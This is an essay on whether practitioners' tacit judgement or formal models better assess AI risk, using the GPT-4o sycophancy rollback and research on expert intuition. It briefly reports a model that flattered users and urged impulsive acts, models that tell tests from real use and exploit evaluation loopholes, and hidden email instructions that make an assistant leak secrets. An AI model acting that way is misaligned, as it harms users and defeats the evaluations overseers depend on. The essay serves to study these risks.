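# When practitioners' tacit knowledge judges AI risks better than formal models

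## Practitioners, formal models and the question of which to trust

Practitioners such as the engineers who deploy artificial intelligence (AI) systems, the testers who attack them and the researchers who train them sometimes sense that a system is dangerous or flawed before any test shows a problem. Often they cannot say exactly why. They draw partly on tacit knowledge, which guides what a person notices and does but which the person cannot fully put into words. A formal model is any explicit procedure that turns stated inputs into a judgement about risk, such as a test with a scoring rule or a calculation of expected losses. Companies and governments use both when they decide whether a system is safe enough to release, and the two can lead to opposite conclusions.

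In April 2025, OpenAI was preparing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in its chatbot, ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update generally looked good on offline evaluations, the sets of test tasks that staff run before a release. It also looked good in an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small number of users and compares their ratings and habits with those of other users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) add in their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, that users were more likely to come back daily to this version. OpenAI also has experienced model designers spend a good deal of time talking to each candidate model, which staff call a "vibe check". Some of them said that the new model "felt" slightly off, but they had no measurements to set against the test results,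 and OpenAI launched the update.

By the end of the weekend, it was clear that the model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. It later called the launch the wrong decision and wrote that the testers had been picking up on something its measurements had missed.

Accounts differ on how much the testers could have explained. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, and that some testers worried more about tone and style. By this account, the testers had noticed something they could not name. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If so, the testers had named the problem and lost the argument, which has more to do with management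 than with any difficulty putting what they noticed into words.

One success is also weak evidence that testers' judgement is reliable. The public learned of this vibe check because the testers were right, and people rarely publish post-mortems on concerns that prove unfounded. The AI newsletter Interconnects, discussing the same episode, describes how testers can talk themselves into believing that a model is good or bad, and how risky it feels to rely on such judgements.

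### What risk means, and three ways to estimate it

Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use (such as cyberattacks), malfunctions (such as unreliable answers or loss of human control) and systemic risks (such as effects on jobs or on people's autonomy). The risk depends on what the software can access as well as on the software itself. For example, an attacker can hide instructions in an email to make an AI assistant leak a company's secrets, but only if the assistant can read and send the company's email.

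The most familiar formal source of judgement is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule used to compare AI systems. Suppose a safety benchmark holds 500 prompts that try to extract harmful material, and a system complies with 40 of them. Its attack success rate is 8 per cent, and anyone can run the same prompts on a rival system and compare. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, surveyed 23 tools and related resources for this kind of testing and found that the benchmark-style ones were convenient in this way but shared a weakness. Because their prompts never change, they may not capture what happens over a long conversation, and they do not cover new attacks until a developer adds them. A single rate also hides differences between cases. The 40 failures might be scattered accidents, or they might all come from one trick that works every time. The rate is 8 per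 cent either way, so someone has to read the logs to find out which.

Red-teaming is a looser kind of test, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail in order to find its weaknesses. The testers usually change their approach as they learn how the system responds. CSET compares it to a bank hiring a team to break into its own vault. The bank must first decide which burglars it fears, because one kind of attack calls for lockpicks and another for personnel files. AI testers make that decision by setting out a threat model, which describes the system, its possible weaknesses and the circumstances in which someone might encounter them. A red team can therefore produce a statistic, as a benchmark does, but the result depends heavily on the testers' skill.

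A quantitative risk model estimates what harm might follow from what a system can do. Its simplest form lists the possible harms, gives each a probability *p* and a severity *s*, and adds up the products *p* × *s*. In an invented example, criminals attempt a certain fraud 200 times a year, each success costs a million dollars, and an AI tool would raise the success rate from 2 to 3 per cent. The tool then adds 200 × 0.01 × $1 million, or $2 million a year, in expected losses. Critics can challenge each number separately, which is the method's merit. Its great weakness is that a harm nobody thought of adds nothing to the total.

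An aggregated forecast combines many people's estimates of how likely an event is. If five forecasters answer 2, 5, 5, 10 and 40 per cent, the median is 5 per cent and the mean is 12.4 per cent, so the result depends heavily on how the estimates are combined. Bengio and colleagues drew on research by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the Forecasting Research Institute to add forecasts to their report. The rule for combining forecasts is explicit, but the forecasts themselves may come from hunches, as may many of the probabilities that experts supply to risk models. Formal models therefore often already contain tacit knowledge, in a form that nobody can inspect.

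All of these methods rely on thin evidence. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which capabilities grow quickly while evidence about risks arrives slowly, so acting early may entrench measures that do not work and acting late may leave people exposed. They also report that AI models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. This is a reason to trust test scores less, but not automatically a reason to trust practitioners more, since a system that behaves differently under test may also behave differently for a human tester.

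### Knowing more than one can tell

In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1946) distinguished knowing facts from knowing how to do things. He imagined a strong chess player who teaches a weak one every rule and maxim he can think of. The weak player memorises them all but still plays badly, because he does not see which maxim fits the position in front of him. A further rule about when to use the maxims would not help, because he would need to know how to apply that rule as well, and so on without end. A newcomer to AI security who had memorised every published attack on chatbots would have much the same problem.

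Ryle thought it always possible in principle to state why a skilled person tends to succeed, but he held that explaining a skill is a different performance from exercising it. Navarro (2021), in *Knowing how to*, traces the current debate to Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson, who in 2001 defended the opposing view that knowing how is a kind of knowledge of facts. Philosophers disagree even about how to reconstruct the endless-rules argument, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*. Risk assessment does not require settling this debate, because the weak player still plays badly whichever theory is right.

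The term "tacit knowledge" goes back to the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, whose best-known statement of the idea, in *The Tacit Dimension*, is that "we can know more than we can tell". His earlier paper *Tacit Knowing* (1962) explains this using face recognition. People attend to a face as a whole, which they can describe, while relying on many details that they can describe only poorly or not at all. British police of the time had a slide file of 550 facial features from which witnesses could assemble a likeness, but the composite served only as one clue among others. Turning attention to the details tends to spoil the skill, much as a word repeated twenty times loses its meaning. Polanyi did allow that taking a skill apart can deepen it, provided the person then puts it back together.

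In an experiment that Polanyi cites, psychologists briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after some of the syllables. The subjects came to anticipate the shock at the right syllables, but when asked which syllables those were, they picked the wrong ones. Experts may likewise give the wrong reasons for their judgments when interviewed. A tester may be right that something is wrong with a model but wrong about why, so refuting the tester's reason does not necessarily refute the warning.

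The sociologist Harry Collins argued in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* that there are three kinds of tacit knowledge, which he called relational, somatic and collective. The kind determines how much of the knowledge a company can hope to write down.

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could put into words but have not. Collins explains in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* that the person who has it often does not realise that anyone needs it. Users of Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, were in roughly this position in spring 2026, when they complained that the tool had become forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces that complaint to a bug that occurred only after a session had been idle for more than an hour. Users could easily have mentioned that they had taken a break, but they had no reason to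 think it mattered. Knowledge of this sort can go into a bug report or a checklist once somebody asks the right question.

Somatic tacit knowledge is knowledge held in the body, such as how to balance on a bicycle. It bears on AI risk mainly through laboratory work. A chatbot can give a novice a correct written protocol for growing cells, but the novice may still ruin the culture for lack of practice. Collins holds that science could in principle spell out such knowledge, but reading a full description of the hand movements would not give the novice the skill to perform them.

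In Collins's account, collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and a person acquires it by living or working there. Taber (2013), in *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, stresses that this account locates the knowledge in society, not in the individual. Collins's example is a master baker. Machines can take over much of the baker's work, but they cannot judge how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable, because that depends on what people accept. Collins sees no way to make such knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee", but leaves open that someone may find one.

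The GPT-4o testers relied on tacit judgement, as a baker does. They had absorbed OpenAI's Model Spec, which discourages sycophancy, but they still had to decide where warmth turns into flattery. OpenAI concedes that vibe checks involve "judgment and taste" as well as the written standard. The line between warmth and flattery also moves. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that when OpenAI later released a less validating model, some users told the company that the new model was cold and that they felt they had lost a friend. A fixed test can record where people drew the line last year, but someone still has to notice when it moves.

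### Secrets and opinions

Tacit knowledge is easy to confuse with private information, which its holder could state but keeps confidential. Collins counts kept secrets as relational tacit knowledge because an outsider can get them only through contact with the person who knows. For risk assessment it is better to separate the two because they call for different remedies. In 2020 Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested how the company's language model handled questions about suicide and eating disorders, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe the debate that followed, in memos and on Slack, about using OpenAI's technology in companion apps. Krueger's worry rested on test results that she could write down and that others could have used in their own risk models if they had been disclosed. An outsider without those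 results might have attributed her worry to a practitioner's instinct. If an insider outperforms a public model because of unpublished data, that is an argument for publishing the data or letting in an auditor, but it is not evidence about intuition.

Opinion is harder to separate out, because a groundless conviction can feel just like expertise to the person who holds it. Ryle's standard is useful here, since it looks for know-how in what people do rather than in what they assert. An engineer who finds every new model alarming may be sincere and may be right about some of them, but the alarm doesn't help identify which ones. It counts as knowledge only if it occurs more often when something is wrong, and psychologists have studied the conditions under which experience makes people reliable in this way. When an AI company surveys its own staff about how dangerous a new model is, the answers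 can mix tacit knowledge, private information and plain opinion, and the totals will not show how much of each they contain.

### What it means to beat a model

A practitioner most plainly beats a formal model by predicting checkable outcomes more accurately. To test this, an observer would compare testers' predictions about which releases the company will have to withdraw with predictions based on evaluations, and count the hits and misses of each over many releases. The GPT-4o launch is only one such case. Catastrophes are even harder to score this way, because nobody wants enough of them to happen to build a record.

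Practitioners can also notice a problem before formal measurements detect it. OpenAI's testers were uneasy before the launch, while the company's own monitoring made the problem clear only two days after it. Claude Code users complained about faults that, according to Anthropic, neither the company's evaluations nor its staff's own use of the product at first reproduced. Human code reviewers had missed the idle-session bug, as had automated tests. For another fault, an instruction to keep answers short, a better benchmark worked where hands-on familiarity had not. The instruction survived several weeks of internal testing until staff ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3 per cent drop in performance. Anyone who raises the alarm at every release will also be early when a problem does occur, so a count of timely warnings means little unless false alarms are counted too.

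A practitioner may also name a danger that the formal model does not cover. OpenAI ran no test for sycophancy before deploying the update, so there was no score to compare with its testers' judgment. Practitioners probably have most to offer in such cases, but their advantage can vanish quickly, because once they name a danger, people can write a test for it. OpenAI began adding sycophancy evaluations after it withdrew the update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that Anthropic had developed one in 2022, three years before OpenAI's testers had only a feeling to go on.

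## How experience produces sound judgement, and when it does not

Psychologists have worked out in some detail how experienced people reach good judgements they cannot explain, and much of this work began with firefighters. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco interviewed 26 fire officers, who had 23 years of experience on average, about difficult incidents (*Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, 1988). Each officer first told the whole story. The interviewers then went back through it and asked what the options were and why the officer chose as they did at each point where they could have acted differently.

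The 32 incidents contained 156 such decision points. The officers compared two or more options at fewer than 12 per cent of them, even though the interviewers had steered their questions towards such comparisons. At 127 of them, the officer recognised the situation as typical and responded in the typical way, usually in less than a minute. Officers rarely thought of themselves as choosing between alternatives, and the interviewers sometimes had to suggest an alternative themselves or ask what a foolish novice might have tried.

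### From a cue to an action

Klein and his co-authors named this process recognition-primed decision making. It begins when a cue, such as the colour of the smoke or the feel of a roof underfoot, matches a pattern in the commander's memory. The pattern is usually a blend of many past fires; officers drew on one specific earlier incident at only three decision points. The match gives the commander expectations about what should happen next and a typical response. If there is time, the commander imagines carrying out that response. If the imagined response works, the commander gives the order. If a problem appears, the commander repairs the plan, or drops it and imagines the next most typical response.

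One officer had to rescue a semi-conscious woman hanging from the metal supports of a highway sign. The usual tool was a harness that fastens at the front, but she was face down. He pictured his crew turning her over and saw that this would put everyone in danger, while fastening the harness from behind would strain her back. A rescue strap had the same drawback. Then he remembered the belt that firefighters use to clip themselves to a ladder, which fastens easily from behind, and sent for one. He decided in less than a minute and never weighed two tools against each other.

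The rescue nearly failed. Ladder belts are made to fit over a firefighter's thick coat, and the woman was so slender that she slipped out. Luckily, a crew on a ladder below caught her. The officer realised only afterwards that a plain rope would have worked. Through recognition, he had quickly found an option that looked workable, but it was not the best one, and he missed its flaw when he tested it in his head.

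Herbert Simon explains the first step of this process in *What Is an "Explanation" of Behavior?* (1992), where he writes that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". A cue gives the expert access to information in memory, which supplies the answer. Simon, like Polanyi, compares this to recognising a familiar face. A chess master playing many weaker opponents at once moves quickly and hardly calculates ahead, yet plays only a little worse than in a tournament. Simon saw no conflict between analysis and this sort of intuition.

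Failing to recognise a situation can also warn an experienced practitioner of danger. In another of the incidents, an officer led his crew into a burning house, found what seemed to be the source of the fire at the back and turned a hose on it. The water had less effect than he expected, and the house was getting very hot but was very quiet. He did not understand what was happening, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The source of the fire was in the basement. The officer credited a "sixth sense", but Klein and colleagues infer that he was responding to a mismatch, because the heat, the noise and the effect of the water did not fit together as they normally do.

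These interviews show how commanders think, but the researchers did not study whether the decisions were correct, and they came across some errors of judgement. They also relied on the officers' memories. To get round this problem, Cohen-Hatton, Butler and Honey (2015), in *An investigation of operational decision making in situ*, used first-person video from real incidents in the United Kingdom, which they coded independently and then used to prompt the participants' recollections. These decisions, too, departed markedly from the textbook models behind official guidance. This makes Klein's description of the process more likely to be accurate, but does not establish when the process gives good answers.

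### When intuition deserves trust

Klein admired expert intuition, and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman had reasons to doubt it. When Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israel Defense Forces, he felt that he got to know each candidate and could predict their performance. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but the feeling persisted. The two men tried for several years to work out where they disagreed, and they report in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) that they agreed on most issues. They agreed that skilled intuition requires an environment with valid cues and enough opportunity to learn them.

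Cue validity is how reliably the signs a judge can observe predict the outcome. In an invented example, a tester feels uneasy about 20 of 100 software releases. Ten of those 20 later fail, compared with 8 of the other 80. The tester's unease is wrong half the time, but it is still a valid cue, because the releases that prompt it fail 50 per cent of the time and the others only 10 per cent. Kahneman and Klein make the same point about poker, where a skilled player can lose any given hand but gets better at finding favourable bets. A stock trader, by contrast, has few valid cues to learn from, because if public information could reliably predict a share's rise, other traders would already have bid up the price.

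People can use valid cues only if they have had the chance to learn them, which takes prolonged practice with quick, clear feedback. The amount of practice depends on the task. A chess master may need 10,000 hours, but a child learns to tell dogs from cats without thousands of examples. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making* (2015), point out that valid cues and the chance to learn them are connected, since experience can give accurate feedback only if the task is predictable. The fire officers could watch for white smoke within a minute of hitting the source of a fire. Neonatal nurses, who sometimes spot infections before blood tests do, also find out fairly soon whether a baby is ill.

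Kahneman and Klein also agreed that people's confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right. Intuitions that come from skill feel the same as those that come from a misleading shortcut. Confidence depends largely on how consistent the available information is, and weak evidence can be very consistent, especially when it is redundant. Five testers who have all tried the same dozen prompts and compared notes may feel very sure of their conclusion, although they have little more evidence than one of them would have alone. A manager should therefore not simply side with whoever sounds surest. Nor is there much reason to discount the judgement of OpenAI's testers because GPT-4o felt only slightly off to them. It is better to ask what cues the task offers and how the tester could have learned them.

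A person who fails these conditions may do better than chance, but a formula will often do better. Statistical rules can find weak cues and apply them in the same way every time, which people cannot. This helps to explain why simple formulas outperformed clinicians in the comparisons that the psychologist Paul Meehl published in 1954. Formulas also tend to do better on highly predictable tasks, where people err mainly through lapses of attention. Practitioners have the best chance of outperforming a formula when the cues are good enough to learn from but the situations are too varied for a formula. Kahneman and Klein add that a formula has demanding requirements, including the right list of variables, an outcome that people can measure reliably and a body of similar cases. For many AI risks, none of these is available. Intuition can also be poor where no good formula exists, so for some questions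 neither deserves much trust.

### Skill in one task and not in the next

In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) argued that researchers had reached opposite conclusions about experts because they had studied different kinds of work. Decision researchers had looked mostly at experts on human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while cognitive scientists had concentrated on subjects such as physics, where the material does not change. Shanteau's review found expertise among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, accountants, grain inspectors and insurance analysts, among others. Experienced stockbrokers, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts performed poorly. The experts who performed well tended to have tasks that were more predictable and gave better feedback.

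AI practitioners do not fit neatly on either list. A language model's behaviour can be as hard to predict as a person's. But as long as the developer leaves the model unchanged, a tester can ask it the same question a thousand times, which a psychiatrist cannot do with a patient. Whether an AI practitioner has a good learning environment may therefore depend less on their job title than on the task they are doing.

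Nurses, physicians and auditors appear on both of Shanteau's lists. Kahneman and Klein call this pattern fractionated expertise, meaning skill in some of a profession's tasks but not in others, and they believe it is the rule. Auditors may be good with hard figures such as accounts receivable but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. Professionals who succeed at one task may become overconfident in another, and neither they nor onlookers can easily see where their skill ends. For example, a red-teamer may reliably get a model to write instructions for a weapon but be unable to judge whether the instructions would work.

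In Klein's experience, people in some professions, such as engineering and weather forecasting, tend to refuse questions outside their competence, perhaps because they get clear feedback and suffer directly from their errors. Someone who has never had such feedback on a question has had no chance to learn that their answers were wrong.

### When experience teaches the wrong lesson

Experience can also make judgement worse. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) retells the story of an early twentieth-century New York physician who was famous for diagnosing typhoid before other symptoms appeared. He felt patients' tongues, and his diagnoses were invariably right because he was spreading the disease with his hands. Every case strengthened his belief in his own skill. Hogarth had earlier called such environments "wicked", because feedback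 in them is missing or misleading, and used "kind" for environments where it is plentiful and accurate.

The 2015 paper refines the idea by comparing the setting in which a person learns with the one in which they later make predictions. The two match in a kind environment, apart from random noise, and differ systematically in a wicked one. In the paper's example, a personnel manager hires only people with high test scores and so never finds out how the low scorers would have done. If the company also gives its new recruits excellent mentors, their success will make the test look better than it is. Later, the local university may lower its admission standards and change the pool of applicants without the manager noticing. More cases may not correct any of these problems, because each new case carries the same distortion.

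An AI company can create the same difficulties for its own staff. If a reviewer blocks every release that worries her, she will never learn which of them would have been harmless. If her warnings lead the company to add safeguards instead, the releases may turn out well because of those warnings, and her record will look worse than it should. When a developer updates a model without changing its name, a customer's engineers may keep applying lessons they learned from the old version.

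Companies can fix some of this. In *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety*, Brooker (2019), writing as an engineer at Amazon Web Services, drew on Hogarth's distinction and concluded that "we must build kind systems." In practice, that would mean making sure people learn, soon and reliably, what happened after they made a judgement.

### Five AI tasks

The table applies these conditions to five tasks that companies ask practitioners to do. Its verdicts are based on general research on expertise, not on direct tests of practitioners doing these tasks.

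| Task | Cues | Speed and quality of feedback | Verdict (author's inference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a prompt that breaks a safeguard | Wording of refusals, partial answers, tricks that worked on similar models | Seconds, and usually clear, for each attempt; none for attacks nobody tried | Good conditions for learning to find weaknesses, poor ones for judging that none remain |
| Predicting that a deployment will fail | Odd outputs in trials, fragile links to other software, a poor fit with what users do | Hours or days for crashes; months or never for gradual harms and cancelled launches | Skill plausible for quick, familiar failures; doubtful for slow or new ones |
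| Triaging a security alert | Unusual log-ins, commands, data transfers or timing | Often quick for alerts that analysts investigate; often missing for those they dismiss | Skill plausible for familiar attacks and false alarms; doubtful for estimating how many attacks slip through |
| Judging how capable a new model is | Success on familiar hard problems, kinds of error, fluency | Immediate where someone can check the answer; slow and ambiguous for overall ability | Skill plausible within the tester's own field; weak for general verdicts |
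| Estimating the chance of a catastrophe | No cues with an established link to the outcome | None for the outcome itself | No good reason to trust intuition |

Breaking safeguards offers the kindest learning environment of the five, because a tester can try hundreds of variations in a day and see each time whether the model complies. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a week without success may mean either that the system is strong or that the tester has run out of ideas. A tester's claim that they can break a system therefore deserves more trust than the same tester's claim that nobody can.

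Practitioners learn more from some failed deployments than from others. An engineer who has connected chatbots to a dozen customer databases will have seen many of the connections break and quickly learned why. But the same engineer may never hear about a user who slowly came to rely on bad advice. GPT-4o's flattery was an intermediate case. OpenAI discovered it within days, soon enough to learn from it, but companies withdraw models too rarely for their staff to get much practice.

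In triage, analysts decide which alerts need urgent attention and which to set aside. They may never learn of most of their errors, because they get no feedback on the alerts they set aside. Suppose an analyst receives 1,000 alerts, investigates 10 and finds 4 real attacks. She learns that her suspicions are right 40 per cent of the time. If there were 6 more attacks among the 990 alerts she dismissed, she caught only 4 out of 10, but she can't learn this from her daily work. Her employer could provide some of the missing feedback by having a colleague investigate a random sample of the dismissed alerts and report back to her.

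A practitioner who has a long conversation with a new model can come away with a strong sense of knowing it, in some ways as Kahneman did with the officer candidates. Kahneman and Klein describe how people unwittingly answer an easier question in place of a hard one, for example by predicting a student's university grades from how early she learned to read. In the same way, a practitioner may judge how capable a model is by how impressive it sounds. A mathematician who tries the model on problems she has solved herself can judge it more reliably, though only on mathematics. General impressions can be wrong even about practitioners' own work, and software developers have misjudged how much AI tools speed up theirs.

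Estimates of catastrophe meet neither condition. The nearest evidence is the psychologist Philip Tetlock's long study of political forecasts, in which highly educated specialists predicted distant political events no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein concluded from it that such events are effectively unpredictable. An AI catastrophe might be more predictable than the fall of a government, but nobody has the record of past cases that would show it. Practitioners may still know something useful about parts of the question, such as how easily an attacker could remove a particular safeguard, but that knowledge does not enable them to judge the overall probability intuitively.

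### When the cues expire

Even the more favourable verdicts in the table depend on cues staying valid long enough for someone to learn them. AI developers replace their models every few months, and each new model may fail in different ways. A tester's instincts could therefore be out of date by the time they are reliable. ChatGPT was released in late 2022, so nobody has close to a fire officer's 23 years of experience with systems of its kind.

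*The brittleness of expertise and why it matters* (Kilov, 2020) gathers evidence that experts often cope badly with changes in their own field. When the psychologists Sternberg and Frensch altered the rules of bridge, expert players generally suffered more than novices. Marchant and colleagues found that experienced accountants were worse than novices at applying a new tax law that had made an old rule obsolete. Because the experts had more habits to unlearn, a red-teamer skilled with one generation of models might likewise do worse on the next than a newcomer.

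Kilov warns against reading too much into such results, since the rule changes in the bridge experiment were arbitrary and some skills, such as reading, carry over well. It is also unclear how much a new AI model resembles a changed rule in bridge. Some of what practitioners know is about the model itself, such as which phrasings get past its refusals, and may stop being true after the next update. They also know about things that change more slowly, such as how attackers make money, what normal traffic on a company's network looks like, or how people behave when a chatbot flatters them.

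Defenders of expert judgement can reply that noticing an anomaly is a separate skill, which may stay useful after particular cues stop being reliable. Kahneman and Klein regard the ability to recognise that a situation is unfamiliar as a mark of authentic expertise. Their example is physicians who realise that a case fits no category they know and start deliberately searching for the diagnosis. The officer in the burning house needed only to know how a normal fire behaves and to act when this one behaved differently, even if he had never seen a hidden basement fire before.

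But his expectations came from the physics of heat and water, which stays the same from one fire to the next. A tester whose expectations come from last year's model may find everything about the new one strange, or be alarmed by the wrong things. Chess experiments that Kilov describes give another reason for caution. Players solved four problems with the same well-known checkmate. On the fifth, experts missed a better solution than the familiar one, though almost all of them found it when they saw the problem on its own. The fire officer noticed something wrong because the usual response had visibly failed, whereas nothing prompted the chess players to look beyond the familiar idea. This suggests that practitioners will be better at sensing trouble when a new model breaks their expectations than when it seems to work as usual, as a model with a hidden flaw may well do.

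No direct evidence establishes how long practitioners' skill at spotting anomalies stays useful as new generations of AI models appear. But Hogarth and colleagues point out that a changing environment can still be kind if people can learn the pattern of change, as they do with the seasons. Someone who has tested six successive models may have learned which weaknesses developers tend to fix and which keep coming back, although six is a small sample.

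Rapid change also weakens the formal alternatives to intuition. One of Kahneman and Klein's requirements for a useful formula is that changing conditions are unlikely to make it obsolete, and AI benchmarks often fail that requirement. Developers can rerun a benchmark on a new model far more quickly than a person can relearn an instinct, but the new score does not show whether models that do well on the benchmark still tend to be safer in use.

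## Testing whether a judgement adds to a model

To test whether a practitioner's judgement adds to a formal model, an assessor has to measure added information, which is the gain in accuracy from using the judgement along with the model's output instead of the output alone. Comparing the practitioner's accuracy with the model's does not show this. A skilled practitioner may add nothing because the model already uses every cue that the skill depends on, while someone who predicts worse than the model overall may know one thing that it leaves out. The methods for measuring added information come mostly from psychology and medicine.

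### The record against unaided judgement

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Meehl drew on about 20 studies to compare clinicians' predictions with those of simple formulas, for outcomes ranging from success at college to violent behaviour. According to Kahneman and Klein, the formulas were more accurate in almost every case, although they used only part of the information the clinicians had.

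Later evidence also favours formal methods, but less strongly. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) pooled studies of human health and behaviour and found formal methods about 10 per cent more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the formal method did substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, so in more than half it had no substantial lead. However, a formula that is only as accurate as an expert is usually much cheaper to run.

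These comparisons concern how people combine information, not whether they notice anything useful. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) include interviewers' ratings among the data that either formal or informal methods can use. A tester's unease about a new AI model could also be an input to a formula. The comparisons are evidence against letting the tester combine that unease with everything else in her head.

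People combine information badly partly because they are inconsistent. *Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) showed how much this reduces accuracy, using data from 29 clinical psychologists. Each had judged whether 861 patients were psychotic or neurotic from their scores on the 11 scales of a personality test. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a formula that reproduced that person's judgements as closely as possible from the 11 scores. He did not use the patients' actual diagnoses, so the formula could contain only the psychologist's own way of weighing the scores, including any mistakes.

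Goldberg found that 86 per cent of the formulas predicted the actual diagnoses more accurately than the psychologists they imitated. The formulas weighed the scores the same way every time, while the psychologists were sometimes bored, tired or distracted. When Goldberg fitted the formulas on a tenth of the cases and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate in 72 per cent of the comparisons.

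The gain was small, however. The typical psychologist's judgements correlated with the diagnoses at 0.28 and the typical formula's at 0.31, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Averaging all 29 psychologists' judgements raised the correlation to 0.35, and replacing that average with a formula did not improve it, presumably because the individual lapses had already cancelled out. A company with several testers could therefore remove much of the noise by averaging their independent ratings. But a formula fitted to the diagnoses themselves reached 0.44, so the psychologists were also partly wrong about which scores mattered.

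### Broken legs

Meehl himself described the kind of case in which a person should overrule a formula. Suppose an equation gives a 90 per cent chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then his doctor reports that he has just broken his leg. The equation has no variable for broken legs, because they are too rare to have affected the data behind it, so a sensible person would set its prediction aside and expect the professor to stay at home.

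Broken-leg cases also occur in AI deployments. An evaluation may have found an AI assistant safe on the assumption that it can only read a company's payment records. If an engineer learns that the company has also given it permission to send payments, the result no longer applies, however good the score was. Anyone can check the permission, and its relevance is obvious. The feeling among OpenAI's testers that GPT-4o was slightly off turned out to be a useful signal, but nobody could have checked it in this way.

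People tend to see too many "broken legs", unusual facts that seem to justify overriding a formula. Almost every case has some unusual detail, and that detail is more vivid than the hundreds of past cases behind the formula. Meehl thought that clinicians did badly partly because they neglected base rates, the overall frequencies of outcomes, when they discussed individual patients. He later said that he avoided case conferences partly because his colleagues relied uncritically on intuition.

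Simple arithmetic shows why a reviewer should overrule a formula sparingly. Suppose a formula correctly classifies 80 of 100 releases as safe or unsafe, and a reviewer reverses 20 of its classifications. If she picks those 20 no better than at random, about 16 of them will have been right, and accuracy will fall from 80 to 68 per cent. To keep accuracy at 80 per cent, half of her reversals must correct the formula's mistakes. If she instead reverses only four classifications, each because of a genuine broken leg, accuracy rises to 84 per cent. Improving on a formula is harder when the formula is more accurate. If it is right 95 times in 100, a reviewer who reverses its classifications at random will be wrong 19 times out of 20.

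### The lens model

A reviewer's record of reversals mixes up what she knows with how well she uses it. The lens model, which grew out of the work of the psychologist Egon Brunswik, separates the two. It treats both the outcome and the person's judgement as things that one can partly predict from the same set of measured cues. Psychologists call the person the judge. Imagine a tester who predicts how much trouble each of a long series of releases will cause, where the cues are the releases' evaluation scores. One formula predicts the actual trouble from the scores, and a second formula, like Goldberg's, predicts the tester's judgement from them. Both are linear, meaning that they multiply each score by a fixed weight and add up the results. The lens model equation is then:

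r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| r | Achievement: the correlation between the judge's predictions and the actual outcomes |
| Re | Predictability of the environment: the correlation between the outcomes and the best linear formula for them |
| Rs | Consistency of the judge: the correlation between the judge's predictions and the linear formula that imitates them |
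| G | Matching: the correlation between the outputs of the two formulas, which is high if the judge weighs the cues much as the environment does |
| C | The correlation between what is left over in the outcomes and what is left over in the judge's predictions, after taking out what each formula explains |

The first term of the equation is the accuracy the judge gets from using the measured cues linearly. The second term comes from everything else, such as a sign that no evaluation measures or two scores that matter only when both are high. C is zero if the tester departs from her usual formula at random, and positive if she departs from it in the right direction on the releases that turn out surprisingly well or badly.

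If Re = 0.7, Rs = 0.8 and G = 0.9, the first half is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.504. The two square roots are about 0.714 and 0.6, so the second half is about 0.43 × C. With C at 0.3, the tester's achievement is about 0.63. The best formula reaches 0.70 on its own, so a company that had to choose between them should choose the formula.

But the company can also use both, by adding the tester's prediction to the formula as an extra input. The formula leaves a share 1−Re² of the variation in outcomes unexplained, and the tester's judgement accounts for a fraction C² of that, so the square of the new correlation is Re² + C²·(1−Re²). Here that is 0.49 + 0.09 × 0.51, or about 0.536, which gives a correlation of 0.73. A person who predicts less accurately than the model can therefore still improve its predictions. If the company combines only the two final predictions, without the separate scores, the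 correlation is 0.72.

| | C = 0.3 | C = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tester alone | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Formula alone | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Formula and tester together | 0.73 | 0.79 |

When C is 0.5, the tester outperforms the formula, but replacing the formula with her judgement would still discard useful information. The two perform equally well when C is about 0.46.

The combined accuracy does not depend on G or Rs. An erratic tester with a G of 0.2, an Rs of 0.5 and a C of 0.5 would have an achievement of only 0.38, and most managers would stop listening to her. Yet adding her judgement would raise the formula's accuracy from 0.70 to 0.79, as much as adding that of the tester in the right-hand column. A tester with a C of zero adds nothing, even if she weighs the evaluation scores perfectly and consistently. These figures assume enough past cases to estimate the weights reliably. With only a few dozen,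 an apparent gain could easily be due to chance.

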